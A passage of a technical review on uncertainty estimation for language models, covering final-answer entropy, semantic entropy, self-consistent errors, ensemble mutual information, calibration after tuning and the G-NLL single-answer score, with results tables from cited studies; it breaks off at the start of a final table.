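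Suppose a model's responses average 0.2 nats per token. Its responses to one question are 5,000 tokens long and always give the same final answer. Its responses to another are 4,000 tokens long and give either of two final answers with equal probability.

| Question | Final-answer entropy | Reasoning entropy | Total | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
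| Two equally likely answers | 0.69 | 799.31 | 800 | 0.2 |

The total makes the second question look more certain, and dividing by length makes the two look the same. Sampling error would hide a difference of 0.69 nats anyway. If each token's surprisal varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average surprisal of ten 5,000-token responses would have a standard error of about 11 nats.

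The reasoning part carries some information about errors, because models tend to write more on problems they get wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested open models on five sets of maths, science and general exam questions. Response length alone detected errors with AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended maths and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. Total surprisal may therefore detect some errors just because it grows with length. But counting tokens is simpler, and length lost more accuracy on new datasets than almost any other signal tested.

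Using only the probabilities of the final answer's tokens doesn't solve the problem, because they are conditional on the reasoning, which has usually settled the answer already. In the second question above, the model could assign a probability near 1 to the final answer in every response, even though half the responses give one answer and half give the other. Althoubi found that the next-token entropy at the answer was unreliable, with an AUROC ranging from 0.389 to 0.803 for a single model, depending on the dataset.

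### Counting final answers

The usual remedy is to sample K whole responses, extract the final answer from each, and compute the entropy of the answer frequencies. Responses with the same final answer are counted together, even if their reasoning differs. If five of eight responses end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36, the shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.90 nats.

This is a plug-in estimate, so it is too low on average, but the bias is less serious here than for free text because short final answers often repeat. The method also works with reasoning models whose APIs don't return token probabilities.

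The program needs a reliable way to extract and match answers. It should treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, and it needs a rule for responses that never reach an answer. In Althoubi's data, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test before Althoubi removed the responses that matched none of the options.

The main drawback is the computation needed to repeat the reasoning for each response. Qwen3, an open model that can run with or without reasoning, averaged 6,324 tokens per response with it and 1,405 without. Sampling eight responses with reasoning therefore takes about 50,000 tokens per question.

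### Tests on reasoning models

Althoubi sampled eight responses to each of 1,171 problems. The models were two sizes each of Qwen3, Olmo 3 Think and Gemma 3, with Qwen3 tested in both thinking and non-thinking modes. Final-answer entropy had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model, and its AUROC varied far less across models than that of entropy at the answer's tokens.

Agreement between answers predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning turned on. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four datasets combined. The larger Qwen3 showed the same pattern, but the result was less consistent on individual datasets.

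One likely reason is that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the smaller Qwen3 to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of dataset and model size. Reasoning also left fewer problems unsolved, and those were harder, which could have distorted the comparison. But when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, the rate still rose in all nine combinations with enough data.

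Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement among sampled responses with the confidence a model states when asked for a number. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice. Agreement is the share of responses that give the most common answer. With two responses, it ranks questions exactly as final-answer entropy does. The table gives average AUROCs.

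| Score | Responses | Maths | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement between two responses is a crude score because the answers either match or don't, so most questions tie. Stated confidence was better on average in all three fields, though not on every task. On law questions with eight responses, agreement had an AUROC of 0.668 and stated confidence had 0.594. Averaging agreement and stated confidence with two responses worked better than using either score alone with eight.

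Lucky guesses also limit how well any score can perform on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of a four-option science test correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew only 18% of the answers. Nothing in its output could separate lucky from unlucky guesses, so Althoubi calculates that the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605.

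### Does falling entropy mean progress?

A program can also measure final-answer entropy partway through the reasoning by stopping there and sampling several continuations. Some methods cut the reasoning short once the entropy is low or stops falling. They assume that a model gets closer to the right answer as it becomes more certain.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, point out that reasoning can reduce the entropy of the final answer without making the right answer more likely. Suppose the right answer and a wrong one start with probability 0.5 each, and the reasoning moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, while the surprisal of the right answer rises from 0.69 to 2.30. The assumption in their title is that reasoning steps that reduce the final-answer entropy also raise the log-probability of the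 right answer on average, though individual steps can lower it.

Testing this at every step would have taken too much computation, so they used a simpler check. They sampled one chain of reasoning per question, stopped it at evenly spaced points, and drew 16 continuations from each. At each point, they counted the answers to estimate the entropy over answers and the surprisal of the right answer. They then computed the correlation between the two along the chain. A positive correlation means the right answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls. The table gives average correlations for seven of their sixteen models on school maths (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and harder algebra problems (MATH).

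| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

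Instruction tuning raised the correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. In a further experiment, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on worked GSM8K solutions, and its correlation rose from negative to positive, which supports training as the cause. However, the Qwen2.5 results show that base models don't always have poor correlations.

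The study attributes the weaker results on MATH to problems that exceed the models' abilities. For the DeepSeek reasoning model, the limit of 600 tokens per response is another likely cause. For comparison, Qwen3 8B averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 with reasoning on. The study counts all responses without a readable answer as the same "null" answer, so the entropy is near zero when nearly all 16 continuations run out of tokens, as may happen early in a long chain. Once some continuations reach the right answer, the entropy and the right answer's probability rise together, and the correlation turns negative.

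These correlations describe changes within one chain, so they don't show how well entropy ranks different questions. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compares whole chains. On GSM8K, the answer was right in 93.2% of chains whose final-answer entropy fell steadily and in 81.7% of the others. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

Length may explain part of the gap, since entropy has more chances to rise at some step in a long chain, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Keeping only the steadily falling chains raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for selecting by chain length and 2.2 for selecting by the entropy after the last step. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also reports that how uncertainty changes over a chain strongly predicts correctness in maths and logic problems.

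### Answers with many claims

Counting final answers works only when responses contain a final answer to extract. A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, and a single entropy value doesn't show which ones are doubtful.

Suppose a biography makes ten independent claims. Nine are certain, and the tenth has two equally likely versions, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. In a second biography, each of the ten claims has a main version with probability 0.987 and one alternative with probability 0.013, so each contributes 0.069 nats and the total is again 0.69. The entropy is the same even though a reader should check one particular claim in the first biography and no claim in the second is more doubtful than the others. Variation in which facts the model mentions also adds entropy, without making any of those facts doubtful.

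Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, divide claim-level scoring into three stages. A program splits the response into claims or sentences, scores each one, and combines the scores if the user wants a single number. In their experiments, scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

The simplest way to score a claim is to sample more responses to the same prompt and check what fraction entail it. If four out of five do, the claim scores 0.8. Bouchard and colleagues found that this kind of check did as well as or better than more complex scores. But a response that omits a claim counts against it, so true but rarely mentioned facts can score low.

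A program can compute an entropy for a claim by sampling answers to short questions about it, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies. *IUQ* (2026) uses the token probabilities of such short answers, because scores based on token probabilities become less effective as responses get longer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* adapts existing uncertainty measures in a similar way and averages the results over five questions per claim.

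The questions have to be worded carefully. "Which prize did the author win in 1920?" assumes that the author won one, so the answers can agree even if the prize is invented. The number of answers also grows quickly. Farquhar and colleagues needed 2,700 short answers to check 150 claims.

*U-Space* (2026) summarizes another method, claim-conditioned probability, as aiming to separate uncertainty about a claim from variation in how the model words the claim.

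### What one long text reveals about entropy

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the spread of long texts with a branching factor, which is e raised to the entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step.

In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, the branching factor (the exponential of the entropy per token) at the start of a response was about 12 for base models and as low as 1.2 for versions aligned by instruction tuning and training on human feedback. Over whole responses, the branching factors usually differed by a factor of two to five. Branching factors of 12 and 1.2 correspond to 2.48 and 0.18 nats per token, which at those rates would total 248 and 18 nats over a hundred tokens. An entropy threshold chosen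 for a base model therefore won't work for its chat version.

Their main theorem concerns a single long text. As the number of tokens N grows, the text's surprisal per token and the average next-token entropy along that same text become almost equal:

(1/N) × |S − C| → 0

Here S is the sequence surprisal and C is the sum of the next-token entropies. The proof uses the fact that the gap between a token's surprisal and the next-token entropy averages zero, whatever tokens came before. The gaps at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum, S − C, grows at most in proportion to N. The variance of the average gap is this variance divided by N², so it shrinks towards zero as N grows.

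The theorem lets a program skip the sum over the vocabulary when it measures entropy per token in long texts, but one text may not give the model's overall entropy per token. Suppose a model writes half its responses in a predictable style at 0.1 nats per token and half in a freer style at 0.5. If the responses are equally long, the overall entropy is about 0.3 nats per token, but any single long response gives about 0.1 or 0.5. The theorem is also less useful for totals. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the gap for a 5,000-token text is typically 0.007 nats per token, but 35 nats in total.

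Yang and colleagues argue that such a substitute is needed because ordinary sampling underestimates entropy. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer exam questions with reasoning and estimated the entropy from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples. The estimate rose steadily with the number of samples, which they attribute to small samples missing rare outputs.

The plain average of surprisals is unbiased for any number of samples, so it can't be the source of this bias. The paper describes the biased method as averaging the surprisals of sampled tokens, but the substitute it recommends for long texts is essentially the same calculation. The account of the experiment calls the method only "Monte Carlo" and gives no formula. A plug-in estimate would show this bias, because its upper limit rises from 1.39 nats with 4 samples to 4.16 with 64.

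Chance could also explain the rise. If rare responses have very high surprisal, most small samples miss them, so the estimate from a single run often rises as samples are added, even though the average over many runs stays level. Converting entropy to a branching factor can't explain the rise. Taking the exponential of a noisy unbiased estimate makes the result too high on average, especially with few samples, so the average would fall as samples are added.

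### Drift as the text gets longer

Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of generated text with the model's log loss, its average surprisal on human-written text. They call a model entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. In base models from four families, log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the length of a text, while the entropy per token of generated text kept rising above it.

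They attribute the rise to accumulated errors. The model occasionally produces a rare token, which becomes part of the text it continues. Few similar texts appeared in its training data, so its next predictions are more spread out, and further rare tokens become more likely.

According to the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in model size shrinks the gap between entropy and log loss by only about 11% for encyclopedia passages and stories, compared with about 50% for computer programs. Instruction tuning and lower temperatures both reduced entropy but increased log loss on human text. In some of the largest tuned models, entropy ended up below log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that a model's entropy could in principle be corrected without raising its log loss, but their procedure is impractical.

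Yang and colleagues found that entropy per token instead usually fell as a response went on, even in base models. The difference in sampling probably explains much of this disagreement, because Yang and colleagues used top-p trimming, which removes the rare tokens that start the drift according to Cao and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. When they replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again as the model continued.

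For long answers sampled from a base model without trimming, part of the entropy may come from stray tokens earlier in the text rather than from doubt about the question. Dividing by length doesn't remove this effect, because the average entropy per token also rises with length.

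## What low and high entropy say about correctness

Predictive entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it can be just as low when the model is wrong as when it is right. The table gives four examples with invented probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the desert question as an example of a question with many correct answers.

| Question | Model's answers | Entropy (nats) | Chance that a sampled answer is right |
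|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie's country of birth? | Poland 0.98, France 0.02 | 0.10 | 98% |
| The capital of Australia? | Sydney 0.98, Canberra 0.02 | 0.10 | 2% |
| A little-known painter's year of birth? | 40 different years, 0.025 each | 3.69 | 2.5% |
| Name an animal that lives in the desert. | 40 desert animals, 0.025 each | 3.69 | 100% |

The questions about Curie's birthplace and Australia produce identical probabilities, although the model has learned the correct answer to the first and a common misconception about the second, which it repeats in nearly every sample. The probabilities also match for the painter's year of birth, which the model guesses, and the desert animals, which are all correct answers. No calculation on these probabilities can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones, however many answers the program samples.

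An ambiguous question can also produce high entropy even when the sampled answers are correct. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers.

### Why entropy predicts errors at all

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about the distribution over meanings, rather than wordings, for questions with exactly one right answer.

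High entropy limits how probable the right answer can be. If there are ten possible meanings and the entropy is at least 1.5 nats, no meaning, including the right one, can have a probability above 0.62. This limit weakens as the number of possible outcomes grows, which makes it nearly useless for plain predictive entropy. A model could give one answer a probability of 0.95 and still reach 1.5 nats by spreading the rest evenly over 200 billion other strings, a tiny fraction of those available.

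Low entropy gives only a statistical guarantee of correctness, and that guarantee depends on the model's overall accuracy. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, one meaning has a probability of at least 0.9. If that meaning is wrong, the right answer has a surprisal of at least 2.30 nats. Suppose the right answer's surprisal averages 0.5 nats over all questions, and half of the questions have entropy this low. Low-entropy errors can then make up at most 22% of all questions (0.5/2.30), or 43% of the low-entropy ones. The actual share may be far smaller, but we can't tell from the entropy alone.

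### Data and knowledge uncertainty

Data uncertainty, often called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in answers that comes from the task itself, as in the desert animals example. Knowledge uncertainty, often called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as in the painter example, and more training data could in principle remove it.

An ensemble of models offers one way to separate them. If p̄ is the average of the distributions p₁ to p_M from M models, then

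H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, which estimates data uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the members disagree and estimates knowledge uncertainty. The table shows three ensembles, each with two models choosing between answers A and B.

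| First model | Second model | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

With only one model, p̄ is the model's own distribution, so the mutual information is always zero. Tomov and colleagues prove that no other formula based on that distribution alone can determine the model's error. Let p be the model's distribution over K possible meanings and p* the true one, and measure the error by KL(p* ‖ p). For the same p, the error is zero if p* equals p, but at least ln K if the only right answer is a meaning with probability 1/K or less under p. At least one such meaning always exists, because the K probabilities sum to 1.

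An ensemble's mutual information can also be a poor guide to correctness. If every member puts most of its probability on Sydney as the capital of Australia, the members agree and the mutual information is close to zero, although the answer is wrong. If half the members put all their probability on A and half on B, and both answers are equally valid, the mutual information is high although the pooled distribution is exactly right.

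### Two labels for the same number

Researchers disagree about what to call a single model's predictive entropy. Kuhn and colleagues treat it as total uncertainty, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also aim to measure the total, because both kinds of uncertainty contribute to errors. Aichberger and colleagues call it the aleatoric uncertainty of the given model. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the given model p and the other models p̃ that the training data could support, averaged over those models:

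E[CE(p, p̃)] = H(p) + E[KL(p ‖ p̃)]

Here predictive entropy is only the first term, and the KL divergence is the epistemic uncertainty. Estimating the KL divergence would require averaging over possible settings of billions of parameters, so most work leaves it out.

The disagreement is about definitions. In a one-model ensemble, the total entropy and the average entropy are equal, so the ensemble formula permits either label, but both can mislead. "Total" suggests that the number includes the risk that the model has learned something false, yet the false Sydney answer scores only 0.10 nats. "Aleatoric" suggests that nothing could reduce the spread, but Aichberger and colleagues use it for the randomness of a given model's output. By that definition, all 3.69 nats for the painter are aleatoric, even though learning the date would remove them.

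### Translation models that copied their input

As mentioned earlier, Malinin and Gales's English-to-German models confidently copied French and German input, which makes total entropy misleading. The table compares total entropy with measures of disagreement between the ten models. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing unusual input from ordinary English, based on the five best outputs from beam search.

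| Score | French | German | Scrambled English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, two estimates | 22–27% | 35–41% | 83% |
| Mutual information | 65% | 76% | 97% |
| Reverse mutual information, two estimates | 75–80% | 82–89% | 97% |

An AUROC of 22% means that a French sentence usually got a lower uncertainty score than an English one. Reversing the score would fix this but ruin detection of scrambled English.

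Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales introduced, averages KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ) instead of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄). It is large when some members give a low probability to the pooled ensemble's output. It also takes less compute, because it can be estimated from the pooled ensemble's outputs without sampling from each member.

Plain mutual information was less reliable. Its AUROC on French fell to 23% when Malinin and Gales pooled the models' probabilities for whole outputs instead of for each token, while the AUROC of reverse mutual information stayed between 74% and 81%.

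Total uncertainty was sometimes a better score than disagreement between models. For finding poor translations of ordinary English sentences into German, it had a prediction rejection ratio of 45.8%, compared with 28.9% for the best disagreement measure.

### Errors repeated in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies "self-consistent errors". A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if fifteen answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. The paper measures how well different scores separate these errors from right answers for four open models and two question datasets. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

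| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |

Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all agree, so semantic entropy fails on them almost by definition. The token-probability results are more informative about predictive entropy, because samples that agree can still have substantial surprisal. Token probabilities kept some signal for Llama and Mistral, with AUROCs of about 0.6, but were close to chance for the two Qwen models.

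As models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama family, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Entropy therefore misses a larger share of the errors that remain in larger models.

Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where agreement among its sampled answers exceeded 0.8. Some agreement on multiple-choice tests comes from the position of the options. In the same study, shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

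A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect errors from the internal activations of the model that gave the answer, then added a classifier based on a second model's activations as it processed the same answer. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes a simpler check that compares the meanings of answers from several models of similar size.

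### Ambiguity and multiple right answers

Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another has several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out information needed to answer. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives average prediction rejection ratios.

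| Questions in the test | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single right answer | 58.7% | 58.9% |
| Several right answers | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Single right answer and missing information | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| All three versions | 42.6% | 42.5% |

When a question has several right answers, correct responses can look uncertain. If a model splits its probability equally among N right answers, each has a surprisal of ln N. Grouping responses by meaning doesn't help, because the answers differ in meaning.

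Missing information has the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to choose one interpretation and answer it confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues counted every such answer as wrong unless the model asked for clarification, but many would be right under a test that accepts any reasonable interpretation.

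Tomov and colleagues found an even larger drop. For questions with several answers, they estimated the true distribution by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For the components of the fire triangle, this gave heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. They tested whether uncertainty scores rank questions by the model's error, KL(p* ‖ p), using a measure interpreted like an AUROC. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one dataset with several answers per question and 0.57 to 0.67 on another. The score for the mutual information of three different models fell from at least 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.60.

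This is a stricter standard than correctness. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but its KL divergence from the Wikipedia distribution is infinite. The results therefore show that entropy is a poor measure of knowledge uncertainty on such questions, but it may not be as poor at detecting wrong answers.

Entropy also can't reliably identify ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Semantic entropy identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.73 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When they trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the prediction rejection ratio of some scores improved by more than ten percentage points. Ambiguity affects standard tests too, since about 16% of TriviaQA's questions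 are ambiguous.

### How post-training changes the link

Low entropy suggests a correct answer when the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled answers at temperature 1 and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did reasoning before the answer.

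Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training objective of base models, which is to give human-written text a high probability. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most likely answers would improve its score on this objective, so training should remove the mismatch. To make this correction, the model has to be able to predict its own distribution over answers before it starts writing, which is harder if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so the argument no longer applies. They prove some steps of this explanation and support the rest with experiments.

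Poor calibration doesn't necessarily harm error detection, which depends only on ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones. In Tomov and colleagues' TriviaQA results, instruction tuning reduced semantic entropy's score from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B, but raised it from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The ranking does get worse when tuning makes all the samples agree. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. All ten fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and for 28.5% with the tuned version. The rate varied with the training method. It was 4.0% for Zephyr and 0.5% for Tülu 3, although both were trained partly with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair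 of answers.

The exact rates depend heavily on how the program groups answers. In Liu's main experiment, 40% of questions had a single group when the program compared word pairs, and 79% when it compared sentence encodings. Entropy computed from the groups is always zero on these questions, so it can't rank them. Next-token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 on them, which suggests that scores based on token probabilities carry a little information even when all the sampled answers fall in one group.

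Token probabilities can also be misleading. Althoubi found that when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a more probable final answer, it was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

Training could also restore the link between entropy and correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and adds a second reward that encourages agreement between samples to track correctness.

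### Estimating knowledge uncertainty with one model

A single distribution isn't enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but changing the prompt can provide more evidence. In iterative prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, a program sends the model a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt, and sends the question again. The method assumes that the added answer will shift the model's probabilities toward that answer if the model hasn't learned a right one, but will leave them unchanged if it has learned several.

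Suppose a model gives A and B with probability 0.5 each. If its second answer doesn't depend on the first, the mutual information between the two answers is zero. If it repeats the first answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is

0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.368

This equals the value for the two-model ensemble with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It has the same limitation, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answers. If almost all of the model's answers are "Sydney", the score is close to zero.

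Iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy in Tomov and colleagues' tests. It scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 to 0.66 on the datasets with several right answers. They consider the method's assumption unrealistic because research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's knowledge shows that models respond to misleading context less predictably than the method assumes.

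Another approach is to rewrite an ambiguous question in several clear versions. If "mix up the letters" becomes one question about a reading disorder and another about a word game, the model may answer each with certainty. The formula is the same as for an ensemble, with question versions in place of models, but its two terms swap meanings. Mutual information now measures ambiguity, and the entropy that remains within each version reflects lack of knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that answers can be redundant or misleading signs of ambiguity, and estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations without generating any answers.

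Rewording a question can also expose instability that sampling misses. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version. A tuned model may therefore answer one wording of a question consistently but give different answers when the question is reworded.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, calculate uncertainty without sampling or rewording. They measure how sensitive the average probability of an answer's tokens is to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If g is the list of these sensitivities, the variance due to uncertain parameters is approximately gᵀΣg, where Σ describes how uncertain the parameters are. Measuring Σ for a large language model requires its training data, so they instead assume that all parameters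 are equally and independently uncertain. The variance is then proportional to the sum of the squared sensitivities. Calculating this sum takes one forward and one backward pass through the model and requires access to its weights. Combined with an estimate of data uncertainty, the score had an average AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, the highest in their comparison, but was close to chance on TriviaQA.

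## Tests of error detection and the single-answer alternative

Most of the AUROCs above come from tests that pair an uncertainty score for each question with a correctness mark for one greedy or low-temperature answer. The mark applies only to that answer, but predictive entropy describes the model's whole distribution over answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions. The remaining probability goes to a single alternative on the first question and is spread evenly over 500 alternatives on the second, so the entropies are 0.69 and 3.80 nats. If the model is calibrated, its top answer has a 50% chance of being right on both questions, so the difference in entropy is misleading here.

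The mismatch is worse when the user sees a randomly sampled answer. If a model answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats whichever answer the user sees. The surprisal is 0.11 nats for Paris and 2.30 nats for London, so surprisal can show when the model has sampled the unlikely answer.

### A score for the most probable answer

Aichberger and colleagues derive a single-answer score from the theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score, for example, is −ln p, where p is the forecast probability of that outcome. Its average over outcomes drawn from the model's own distribution is predictive entropy.

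The zero-one score is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most probable answer and 1 otherwise. If y* is the model's most probable answer, the average penalty is

1 − p(y* | x)

In the earlier example with three capitals, Paris has probability 0.5, so this value is also 0.5. Aichberger and colleagues instead use the surprisal, −ln p(y* | x), because it ranks questions in the same order and is easier to compute when probabilities are tiny.

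The paper's printed formula for the zero-one score contains a slip. It assigns a score of 1 − p, where p is the top answer's probability, only when the outcome is the top answer. The average score is then p(1 − p), which is the same for a top answer with probability 0.9 as for one with probability 0.1. The ordinary zero-one score gives the result the paper uses.

Both scoring rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster who reports the true distribution can't lower the expected penalty by reporting a different one. But many forecasts have the same expected zero-one penalty, because that penalty depends only on which answer the forecast ranks first. The resulting uncertainty score therefore ignores how the remaining probability is spread and gives the two questions above the same value.

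The single-answer measure doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. Its full derivation has a second term for knowledge uncertainty, which depends on the top answers of other models that the training data could support. Suppose the given model puts 0.98 on Sydney as the capital of Australia and 0.02 on Canberra, while half of the plausible models favour Canberra. The total uncertainty is then 0.5, of which the first term contributes only 0.02. Aichberger and colleagues leave out the second term because it is as hard to estimate as its counterpart for entropy.

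### Min-entropy and the greedy answer

The surprisal of the most probable answer is also known as the min-entropy. It belongs to a family of measures called Rényi entropies:

H_α = ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. Larger values of α give more weight to probable answers, and in the limit only the most probable answer counts. For the three capitals, the values are 0.943 nats for Shannon entropy, 0.868 for α = 2 and 0.693 for min-entropy.

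Min-entropy can't exceed predictive entropy. No answer has a lower surprisal than the most probable one, so the average surprisal can't be lower either.

Finding the most probable answer exactly would require searching every possible string. Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead and call its surprisal G-NLL (NLL is negative log-likelihood). Fadeeva and colleagues' toolkit already included the probability of the most likely answer as a baseline, called "maximum sequence probability", but without this derivation.

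G-NLL can be higher than predictive entropy because greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. In the earlier example, greedy decoding produces a sentence with probability 0.06 even though "Paris" has probability 0.4. The min-entropy is 0.92 nats, the predictive entropy is 2.05 nats and G-NLL is 2.81 nats.

Such failures were rare in the simulations with small artificial models. Greedy decoding found the most probable answer with high probability in all but one combination of vocabulary size and answer length. For that combination, a beam search that kept two candidates was enough. Real answers are much longer than the four tokens used there, so this is only weak evidence about real models.

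### How the single answer compares with sampling

Aichberger and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (simple maths word problems) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google). The models answered each question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

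Short answers were marked in two ways, by word overlap with the reference and by Llama 3.1 70B as judge. Sentence-length answers were marked only by the judge. This gives 18 settings, each averaged over the three datasets. The sampling methods used ten answers per question, at a temperature tuned for each dataset, while G-NLL used only the greedy answer. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Short answers, word overlap | Short answers, model judge | Sentences, model judge | All settings |
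|---|---|---|---|---|
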